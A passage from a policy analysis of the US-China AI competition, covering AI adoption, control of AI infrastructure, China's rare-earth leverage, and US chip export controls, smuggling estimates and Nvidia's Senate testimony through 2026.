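The same paper notes that traditional industrial robots use only limited AI, so the installations show that China is good at automating factories, not that its factories already run on AI. That experience should help China if robots become more intelligent. CSET's *Physical AI* cautions that this may not happen soon, because robots that navigate changing surroundings on their own need software, hardware and data that don't yet exist at scale. China's humanoid robot makers also depend on Nvidia's chips and software, according to MERICS.

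The clearest productivity gains are in software, but faster coding at Anthropic has not sped up its research by as much because a shortage of chips still delays experiments. Similarly, when one step speeds up in an economy, work piles up at the next. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the following decade. Weak results from AI so far therefore do not show whether large gains will come later.

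### Who leads in use

China leads in industrial robots and probably in automated ports. The United States probably leads in software, where its developers have the best coding models and already rely on them heavily. It has nearly three times as many companies developing AI for healthcare as China, but China has put DeepSeek into many hospitals, and it is unclear which country's doctors use AI more. There is too little evidence to name a leader in transport or energy. RAND recorded military ties for 30 percent of the American companies in its data and 16 percent of the Chinese ones, but it considers the Chinese figure too low, so the comparison doesn't show which country leads in defence.

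Recorded Future, a security company, compared the two countries in 2025 on several measures, including the spread of technology, and found that China either trailed or had no clear lead on each. The comparison came too early to show any effect of AI+.

Klaassen and McDonald cite Ding's book to support their case that China may be ahead, though Ding himself favoured the United States. Klaassen and McDonald's best evidence comes from factories and ports, while Ding cares most about how widely a technology spreads through the economy. By his standard, China could automate its factories very well and still fall behind if its offices, shops and clinics changed little, which is roughly what he thinks happened to Japan. But manufacturing employs about 105 million people in China and 13 million in the United States, so success in factories alone would do more for China than for the United States.

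### What a few months of model quality are worth

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose the benefit a country gets from AI is the share of its economy that uses AI, multiplied by the average gain to each user. If better models raise that gain by a factor of *r* each year, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's gain per user larger by a factor of

r^(L/12).

If the gain grows by 20 percent a year, a four-month lead is worth about 6 percent, and a follower with 42.5 percent adoption could match a leader with 40 percent. If the gain doubles every year, the lead is worth 26 percent, and the follower would need about 50 percent adoption. When adoption rises by ten percentage points a year, the follower needs three months of extra adoption in the first case and a full year in the second. A lead in quality therefore matters more when AI is improving quickly, but a country can lose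 the benefit through fairly ordinary delays in adopting it.

The calculation assumes that each country uses only its own models, but in practice companies mix them. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, mostly because they are cheap, perform close to the frontier and are easy to customise. American companies can therefore gain from Chinese inventions, just as Chinese factories gain from Japanese robots.

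Developers' choices also suggest that a lead of a few months often matters less than price. 刘 reports RAND's figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between hundreds of models. Chinese models' share of traffic among the service's leading models rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to about half in April 2026, at roughly a fifth to a quarter of the price of American models of similar ability. OpenRouter's users are unusually sensitive to cost, and another RAND study found that Chinese models' share of worldwide web traffic rose only from 3 to 13 percent. Still, many skilled programmers were content with a model that was slightly behind.

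Rhodium Group describes companies using cheap open models for routine tasks and frontier models for the most complex ones. A difference of a few months between models matters most for the complex work, especially hacking, because an older model may fail at a job that a newer one can finish.

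## What it means to control AI infrastructure

A hospital or factory that adopts AI needs data centres to run it, and data centres need chips, electricity and cables. McBride's article in Just Security lists control of this infrastructure as one of three conditions for winning the AI competition. In 2023 he judged that the United States had the advantage because American companies owned the most advanced infrastructure. But he uses "ownership" to cover several kinds of control, and different companies and governments often hold each kind.

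### Location, ownership, operation and supply

At least four parties have some power over a data centre. The government of the country where it stands can tax it, cut off its electricity or send in the police. The owner takes the profits and decides whether to expand or sell. The operator runs the machines, chooses the customers and can cut off their access. Suppliers can refuse to send more chips, spare parts or software updates, and the governments with authority over those suppliers can block them from doing so.

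A data centre in a Gulf state might be owned by a local investment fund, operated by an American cloud company and filled with Nvidia chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. In a serious dispute, the Gulf government could quickly seize the building. It would then have thousands of working chips, but not the operator's staff or software, and the American government could block replacements. The centre would lose value as parts failed and newer chips went elsewhere. The American government could also stop the centre from expanding and perhaps get the operator to cut off customers, but it couldn't recover the chips.

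Washington could also learn a lot from its central position in AI infrastructure. The US CLOUD Act requires cloud providers headquartered in the United States to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Capri (2026), in *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure*, points out that, with the right legal process, this could include users' prompts, the models' answers and records of who used the system and when.

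Now suppose a Chinese company owns and operates a similar data centre in Texas. The company would earn the profits and might see its customers' data. The centre might also be very useful in calm times, since Chinese developers already rent computing power abroad. But American officials could close it within a day, so China couldn't rely on it in a conflict.

Statistics usually record only one kind of control. A count by location would assign these two data centres to the Gulf and the United States, a count by owner to the Gulf and China, and a count by operator to the United States and China. The American government and its partners could stop the supply of new chips to both.

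Arrangements like the Gulf one are common. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks more than 170 projects by countries that want their own AI infrastructure and models. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Späth's paper for the Austrian institute oiip concludes that almost no state can control every layer itself, and that most can only choose whom to depend on.

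### Rhodium Group's eight layers

In August 2026 Rhodium Group compared China with a bloc it calls the G7+ across the whole AI stack, the layers of supply that AI depends on. The G7+ consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

The comparison starts with each side's share of world production, usually based on factory location. The researchers convert each share to a score from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant), in their worked example by multiplying it by four. The bloc makes 83 percent of the world's etching machines, so it scores 3.3. They average the scores for ten kinds of machine to get 3.5 for chipmaking equipment, then average that score with those for materials, older chips, leading-edge chips and memory to get 3.2 for semiconductors. For a few products they also count the size of each side's market, and for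 AI models they use test results and downloads.

| Layer | US | Other G7+ | G7+ total | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (mobile networks, cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
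| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

The bloc leads in four layers and China in three, with a tie in AI models. On its own, the United States is clearly ahead of China only in cloud infrastructure and applications. A simple average of the eight layers gives the bloc about 2.2, China 1.7 and the United States 1.3. This average is a crude measure because it counts phone assembly as heavily as advanced chips, but it shows how much of the bloc's advantage belongs to America's partners. Rhodium Group also judges that China is the only country with a credible path to near self-sufficiency across all eight layers.

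The United States scores 0.7 for semiconductors, almost the same as China, because the scores are based on place of manufacture and have no separate entry for chip design. Yet according to Capri, the American company Nvidia has about 85 percent of the market for the chips that train frontier models. American companies also still have the best AI models, but the two countries tie in that category because the scoring includes downloads of open-weight models, where China is ahead.

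Averaging causes a bigger problem, because a shortage at one step can stop everything after it. Suppose China took over the entire market for lithography machines, which only the bloc now makes. The bloc's equipment score would fall only from 3.5 to 3.1, and its semiconductor score from 3.2 to 3.1, even though it would have lost one of its strongest means of pressuring China. The index is a reasonable guide to who makes what, but judging whether one side can coerce the other also requires knowing how quickly the target could find a substitute and which government has the legal power to stop a sale.

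### Compute, electricity and chips

| Resource | US or G7+ share | China's share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity | US: 75% | 15% | April 2025 |
| Electricity available for data centres | G7+: about 33% | About 40% | 2030 forecast |
| Leading-edge chip production | G7+: 91% | 7% | 2026 |
| Older types of chip | G7+: 51% | 40% | 2025 |
| New subsea cables | G7+: nearly 90% | 10% | 2020–2024 |
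| Germanium production | Not given | 79% | 2024 |

These figures come from Rhodium Group, which took the first row from Epoch AI. I calculated the electricity shares from the energy scores.

The compute estimate is old for such a fast-growing industry. American companies spent five times as much on AI data centres as Chinese companies in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, so the American share may have risen since.

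China's strength is electricity. Rhodium Group forecasts that by 2030 China will have enough to supply 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the American figure. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) China has recently added about 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year, and most of its coal plants run less than half the time. In the United States, developers face long waits for permits, grid connections and equipment such as turbines.

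Much of this advantage disappears if China has to use its own chips. Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing, so 280 gigawatts powering Huawei systems would do about as much computing as 110 gigawatts powering Nvidia systems. That would roughly equal the American total implied by the energy scores, but it would be only about half of the whole bloc's total.

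China also has to make the chips. TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation is alone more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC. If China wastes many of the processors it makes and uses a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity for AI, Rhodium Group expects it to be able to make enough for about 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027. In Rhodium's most favourable scenario, China could make enough for more than 6 million, which is about the number of Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in the year to September 2025.

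Even those processors would need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data fast enough to keep them busy. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply about 85 percent of it, and the American company Micron supplies the rest. China's CXMT was aiming to mass-produce an older generation of this memory in 2026. For the next few years, then, China is more likely to run short of chips and memory than of power.

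China is much stronger in older chips, which manage power, read sensors and control motors. A humanoid robot may contain about 1,000 of them. China's share of production rose from about 17 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2025, and Rhodium Group expects it to reach about half by 2030.

### Who owns the cables and the chipmaking machines

McBride wrote that American companies owned most of the world's deep-sea cables. Capri says that Silicon Valley's technology giants own and operate 70 percent of the usable cables, but he gives no source. Rhodium Group's figure of nearly 90 percent for new cables measures installation rather than ownership, and it covers companies from the whole bloc. American companies certainly own a lot of cable, and Meta plans to lay a 40,000-kilometre cable around the world. They may own most of the world's cables, but these figures don't establish that.

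Ownership also matters less than McBride suggests. Google and Meta backed the Pacific Light Cable Network, which was to link the United States directly to Hong Kong. In 2020 American regulators blocked the Hong Kong section because they feared Chinese espionage. They could do this because one end of the cable was on American soil, and they could presumably have done the same to a cable with Chinese owners. The United States would have much less influence over a Chinese cable between Asia and Africa. China's main builder of subsea cables, HMN Tech, concentrates on links to developing countries.

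McBride's claim that Taiwan's chipmakers depend on equipment owned and developed in the United States is only partly right. American companies such as KLA make essential machines, but so do ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. TSMC also owns the machines it buys, though its suppliers still have leverage because the machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

China's own factories are in the same position. Chinese companies own and operate them in China, but foreign suppliers account for about three-quarters of the country's market for chipmaking equipment. Rhodium Group expects many of the machines to degrade and eventually fail without foreign servicing. The United States also claims legal authority over some foreign-made equipment and uses that authority to enforce its chip rules. It therefore has great influence over chipmaking, but much of that influence comes through Dutch, Japanese,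 Taiwanese and South Korean companies.

### The power to watch and the power to cut off

McBride's account of this kind of influence draws on *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which starts with how global networks grow. Banks want to join the payment system that other banks already use, and internet companies want to connect where the traffic already is. A few hubs therefore handle most of the activity and are hard to avoid. Companies build these hubs to save money, but governments can use them to coerce other states.

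They can do so in two ways. A government that can get information from a hub can see what its rivals are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone. A government may also be able to keep others out of a hub, which is the "chokepoint effect".

A government needs legal or physical authority over a hub to monitor its use or deny others access to it. If hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together. The government also needs domestic institutions, such as an agency that can demand records or refuse licences. Privacy law can limit monitoring, as it does in the European Union, and companies may resist being used for either purpose.

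Farrell and Newman test the theory on two networks, SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries payment messages for about 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies could use it to monitor countries and to cut them off, as long as the allies agreed. On the internet, Washington could collect information from American companies without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

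AI fits this pattern fairly well. The United States can get information from American cloud companies on its own authority, but it needs its allies to cut off advanced chips, as it does with SWIFT. It can cut off access to a closed American model without them. In 2026 Anthropic suddenly withdrew Fable 5 from all users, days after its release, because of an export-control order.

Farrell and Newman argued that dependence between countries was becoming more lopsided, mostly in America's favour, though China was also increasingly able to use the resulting power. They rejected the older liberal view that trade makes countries depend on each other. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected networks to develop several hubs and the imbalances between countries to shrink, and Nye argued that states would hesitate to attack systems they also relied on.

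### China's rare-earth controls

China can now use the same kind of power against the United States. Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, robots, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It is also the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency figures that Rhodium Group cites.

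China restricted exports of germanium and gallium in 2023 in response to American chip controls, and in 2024 it generally banned sales of both metals to the United States. Germanium goes into the glass cores of fibre-optic cables, and one rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack.

China imposed the rare-earth controls in April 2025, after new American tariffs. Exporters now needed a licence for each sale of seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep working at high temperatures. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) describes how, within weeks, buyers in North America, Europe and East Asia were scrambling for supplies and a few factories were considering shorter shifts. In June the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, complained that China had "cornered the market". *The twilight of tech unilateralism*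 (Farrell) takes the remark as a sign that Washington had noticed its own weakness.

In October 2025 China announced much broader export controls. They covered five more rare earths, along with processing technology and equipment, and applied to some goods made outside China. A foreign company could need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value of its materials. The United States had long used similar rules to control foreign-made chips.

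President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff, but he and Xi Jinping reached a truce within weeks. China suspended the October rules from 7 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington dropped the tariff threat and agreed to roll back a recent expansion of its restrictions on Chinese companies. The law firm Jones Day (2025) identifies that expansion as the Affiliates Rule, which had extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.

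China clearly gained something from its threat, but the truce reversed only a recent addition to the American controls, and China had to suspend its own new rules in return. Neither government gave up its main source of leverage. Around this time Farrell told the New York Times that the two countries were in "a much more delicate stage of mutual interdependence", a remark he records in his newsletter. That is closer to what Keohane and Nye expected than his 2019 article was, although the reason fits his own theory. China already dominated refining, and it has now built the licensing system it needed to exploit that dominance.

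On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force. China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States until 27 January, but still forbids sales for military use, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

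Licences let China treat America's partners differently from one another. Japan imported 13 tons of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2026, down 82 percent from a year earlier, and received none from China in four of the six months, according to Japanese finance ministry figures in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). In October, by contrast, China's commerce ministry offered to keep helping European buyers get licences and asked Europe to help resolve Chinese companies' licensing cases in return, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Rhodium Group scores the G7+ as one bloc, but China can bargain with its members separately.

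If China halted all rare-earth exports, American AI models would keep running in existing data centres, just as the seized centre in the Gulf would keep running. The damage would fall first on companies making motors, robots and new equipment. It could last a long time, because a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop on average. China's leverage will therefore probably last into the 2030s, though each time China uses it, other countries have more reason to pay for their own mines and refineries.

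## Export controls on chips, 2022 to 2026

The United States began restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, and China responded by restricting gallium and germanium. The American controls are the most serious attempt so far by any government to gain a lasting advantage from its control of AI infrastructure. Four years later, Chinese companies are clearly short of chips, but they have also obtained a great many that American officials meant to keep from them. The US government has also changed its mind more than once about which chips to restrict.

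### How the law measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company needs a BIS licence to send a covered chip to China. For most of the period, BIS has applied a "presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse a licence unless they see an unusual reason to grant it. The controls also apply to chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology or equipment, which include practically every advanced chip.

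The main legal measure of a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second at its theoretical peak, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models in 2023, can do 989.5 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

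2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. The legal calculation excludes that shortcut.

Since October 2023 the main limit has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which the H100 exceeds more than threefold. The controls also cover some weaker chips, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This lower tier includes chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Without a density test, a company could get around the main limit by buying many small chips and wiring them together.

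Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay under these limits. It does 148 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368, just 32 points under the limit. Its density is about 2.9, also just under the limit.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and therefore the same TPP, but its memory is larger and faster. TPP doesn't measure memory, which matters a lot once a model is in use. To generate each word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, so it can outperform the H100 at some kinds of inference.

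| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | October 2023 limit (TPP 4,800) | January 2026 limits (TPP 21,000; memory 6,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Under | Under both |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Over | Under both |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Over | Under both |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Over | Over both |

### The first rules and the chips built to fit them

A year after the first controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security restated its worries about weapons and surveillance in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Officials had limited the controls to a few cutting-edge products because they also wanted to avoid undercutting America's technology leadership or interfering too much with trade.

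The original controls covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then in wide use, scored 4,992. Nvidia kept the processors of the A100 and H100, slowed the connections between chips, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which the original controls allowed. Many people in early 2025 nonetheless took DeepSeek's success as proof that export controls had failed.

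In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added the density test. It also began requiring licences for sales to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, wherever they operated, and for sales to many countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. The changes took effect on 17 November 2023. Some companies had complained that the 2022 rule came without warning. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. People who favour selling chips to China still make this argument.

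In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. By then it was clear that China would try to replace the chips it couldn't buy, so officials targeted its ability to make its own.

### The diffusion rule and the H20

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system whose terms depended on how far Washington trusted each country, and it covered the weights of some advanced models as well as chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries that accepted security conditions. The system would also have made it harder to send chips to China through a third country.

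Companies were to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from US partner countries that disliked how the rule classified them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that it was unclear what the promised replacement would look like.

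When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, exporters asked whether Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed a licence to buy advanced chips. The rule had moved that requirement, which dated from 2023, to a different part of the regulations, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). For about a year before that, exporters could claim to be unsure whether a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, for example, needed a licence.

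In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, because of the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chip in a supercomputer. The requirement also applied to other chips with similar memory or connection speeds, which TPP does not measure. In July the administration reversed course and said it would grant licences. Officials linked the decision to negotiations over rare earths, and argued that Chinese developers should keep depending on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

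The United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again within four months. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it, and China turned away much of the supply.

### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. In December, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would take 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance of the H20, which his administration had blocked eight months earlier.

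The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on 15 January 2026. Officials now review license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit seems chosen to include AMD's MI325X, a competitor to the H200 with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are well above both limits.

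The exporter has to show that the export won't delay chip deliveries to American customers or take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the exporter has to list any remote users in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

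The volume cap is looser than it may sound. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it can apply to send 500,000 to China. Older sales count towards that million even if American companies have since moved on to better chips.

The policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips, which are made in Taiwan, have to enter the country before they can go to China. This allows American laboratories to test them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but bringing the chips in first lets the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff, which is what Trump called the payment.

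Oddly, the rule gave a Chinese company some chance of approval if it applied for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but kept the presumption of denial if it wanted the same chips for one in Malaysia, where American officials would presumably find them easier to inspect.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Singapore or Malaysia by renting time on them over the internet, without the chips entering China. The controls mostly covered sales and shipments, so a non-Chinese company could generally buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Southeast Asia and rent them to Chinese developers.

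The Commerce Department moved against this in November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the result the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

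*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that are networked to work as one. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so about 758 of them would reach the threshold, as would about 333 B200s.

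The threshold is a small amount of computing by current standards, but it is enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. The company reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A cluster of 758 H800s, which would fall just under the threshold, could have done that in five months. A developer could also rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. This would work well for answering users' questions, which doesn't require all the chips to work together, but badly for training one large model.

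The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Computing for shop and social media recommendation systems is exempt. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

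Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. If the government is right, some data centre operators have been breaking the law without realising it. The same document finally repealed the diffusion rule, though BIS kept parts of it, including its worldwide authority over foreign-made chips.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research company SemiAnalysis, describes quick effects. It cites a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans. The paper also points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.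 The November rule doesn't seem to close this gap, because it applies when chips are exported or change hands abroad.

### How many chips reached China

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. By comparison, Rhodium Group forecasts that Huawei could produce about 1.2 million chips in all of 2027.

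The company's basic method is to compare how many AI chips leave factories with how many turn up in known data centres outside China. The first number has consistently been much larger. Much of that evidence is private, but Nanos and colleagues also use public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China.

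Breaking an American export rule isn't a crime in China, so importers have little reason to hide smuggled servers from Chinese customs, which is why the servers appear in official statistics.

The 75-fold gap doesn't prove much by itself, because the trade category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence. Units in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each. An ordinary server costs a small fraction of that, so AI servers must account for nearly all of the value.

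SemiAnalysis puts the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would need between 0.3 and 0.45 gigawatts depending on the model. The public figures therefore account for less than a third of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. The rest of the estimate has to come from earlier years, from trade missing from these statistics, or from private data that outsiders can't check. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is re-exports from the United States, and some of those could be H200s sold under licence. Even so, 220,000 chips would be a lot, and the $11 billion leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

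### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. American lawmakers suspect that many of the Nvidia chips it bought ended up in China or serving Chinese customers. The case drew more attention after reports that Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. According to a headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, his ties to her "enabled" more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China.

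That figure doesn't show how much of the trade was illegal. Megaspeed broke the rules if it moved restricted chips into China without a licence. If it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, it was probably doing what the November rule was written to stop, but much of that may have been lawful at the time. A company with a Chinese parent would have needed a licence even to buy the chips.

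Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, having resigned and been reinstated the month before. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

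Huang was more guarded about Nvidia's own role. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Under American export law, a seller can be liable even without that belief, if it was aware of a high probability of diversion or deliberately avoided finding out. The testimony doesn't settle whether Nvidia is liable, which is a matter for investigators.

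Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it and has created a chief compliance officer position. These steps could help, but a company that earns money from each sale has limited reason to scrutinize its customers, and BIS has to enforce the controls on a worldwide trade in machines small enough to fit in a van.

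### Whether the controls have held China back

Chinese developers often say that they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to training with less computing power. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Moonshot's decision to stop taking subscriptions for Kimi K3 is also consistent with a shortage of computing power.

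The shortage is real. Chinese developers might exaggerate it to get the controls lifted or to excuse a weaker model, but turning away paying customers loses them money, and admitting to a shortage in a technical report does not help their reputation. It is harder to say how much of the shortage the controls caused, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. The controls explain some of that difference, since there is less reason to build a data centre without good chips to put in it, but American companies also have more money.

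China's own chips have not replaced those it lost to the controls. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside estimates were higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled processors that TSMC made without knowing they were for Huawei. Rhodium's forecast for 2027 is several times Kessler's figure. Production is growing, but it still depends on foreign equipment and high-bandwidth memory, both of which the United States and its allies restrict. The equipment controls may well matter more than the chip controls, because lithography machines, unlike chips, cannot be rented over the internet, and a smuggled machine would still need the manufacturer's engineers.

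The other way to cope with a shortage is to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek did this impressively with V3, which used only a small part of the model for each word and did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The controls probably pushed Chinese companies towards efficiency, which is why they are often said to have backfired, but a more efficient method is more useful to a company with more chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them in far larger data centres.

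The US lead in model quality is a poor guide to whether the export controls worked. The best Chinese models were months behind before the controls had much effect, and they are months behind now. No one knows what would have happened without the controls, so supporters can say that China would have caught up, and opponents can say that four years of restrictions have achieved nothing visible. The effects are easier to see in how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run. Since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the chips, the advantage the United States has gained from restricting supply looks real but smaller than the policy's designers hoped.

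### Selling chips or withholding them

At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, wants much stricter regulation of AI than most Republicans do, but she agreed with Scott about China. The reasoning is that Chinese developers lack chips more than anything else, China's armed forces could benefit from any that reach the country, and a sale can't be undone.

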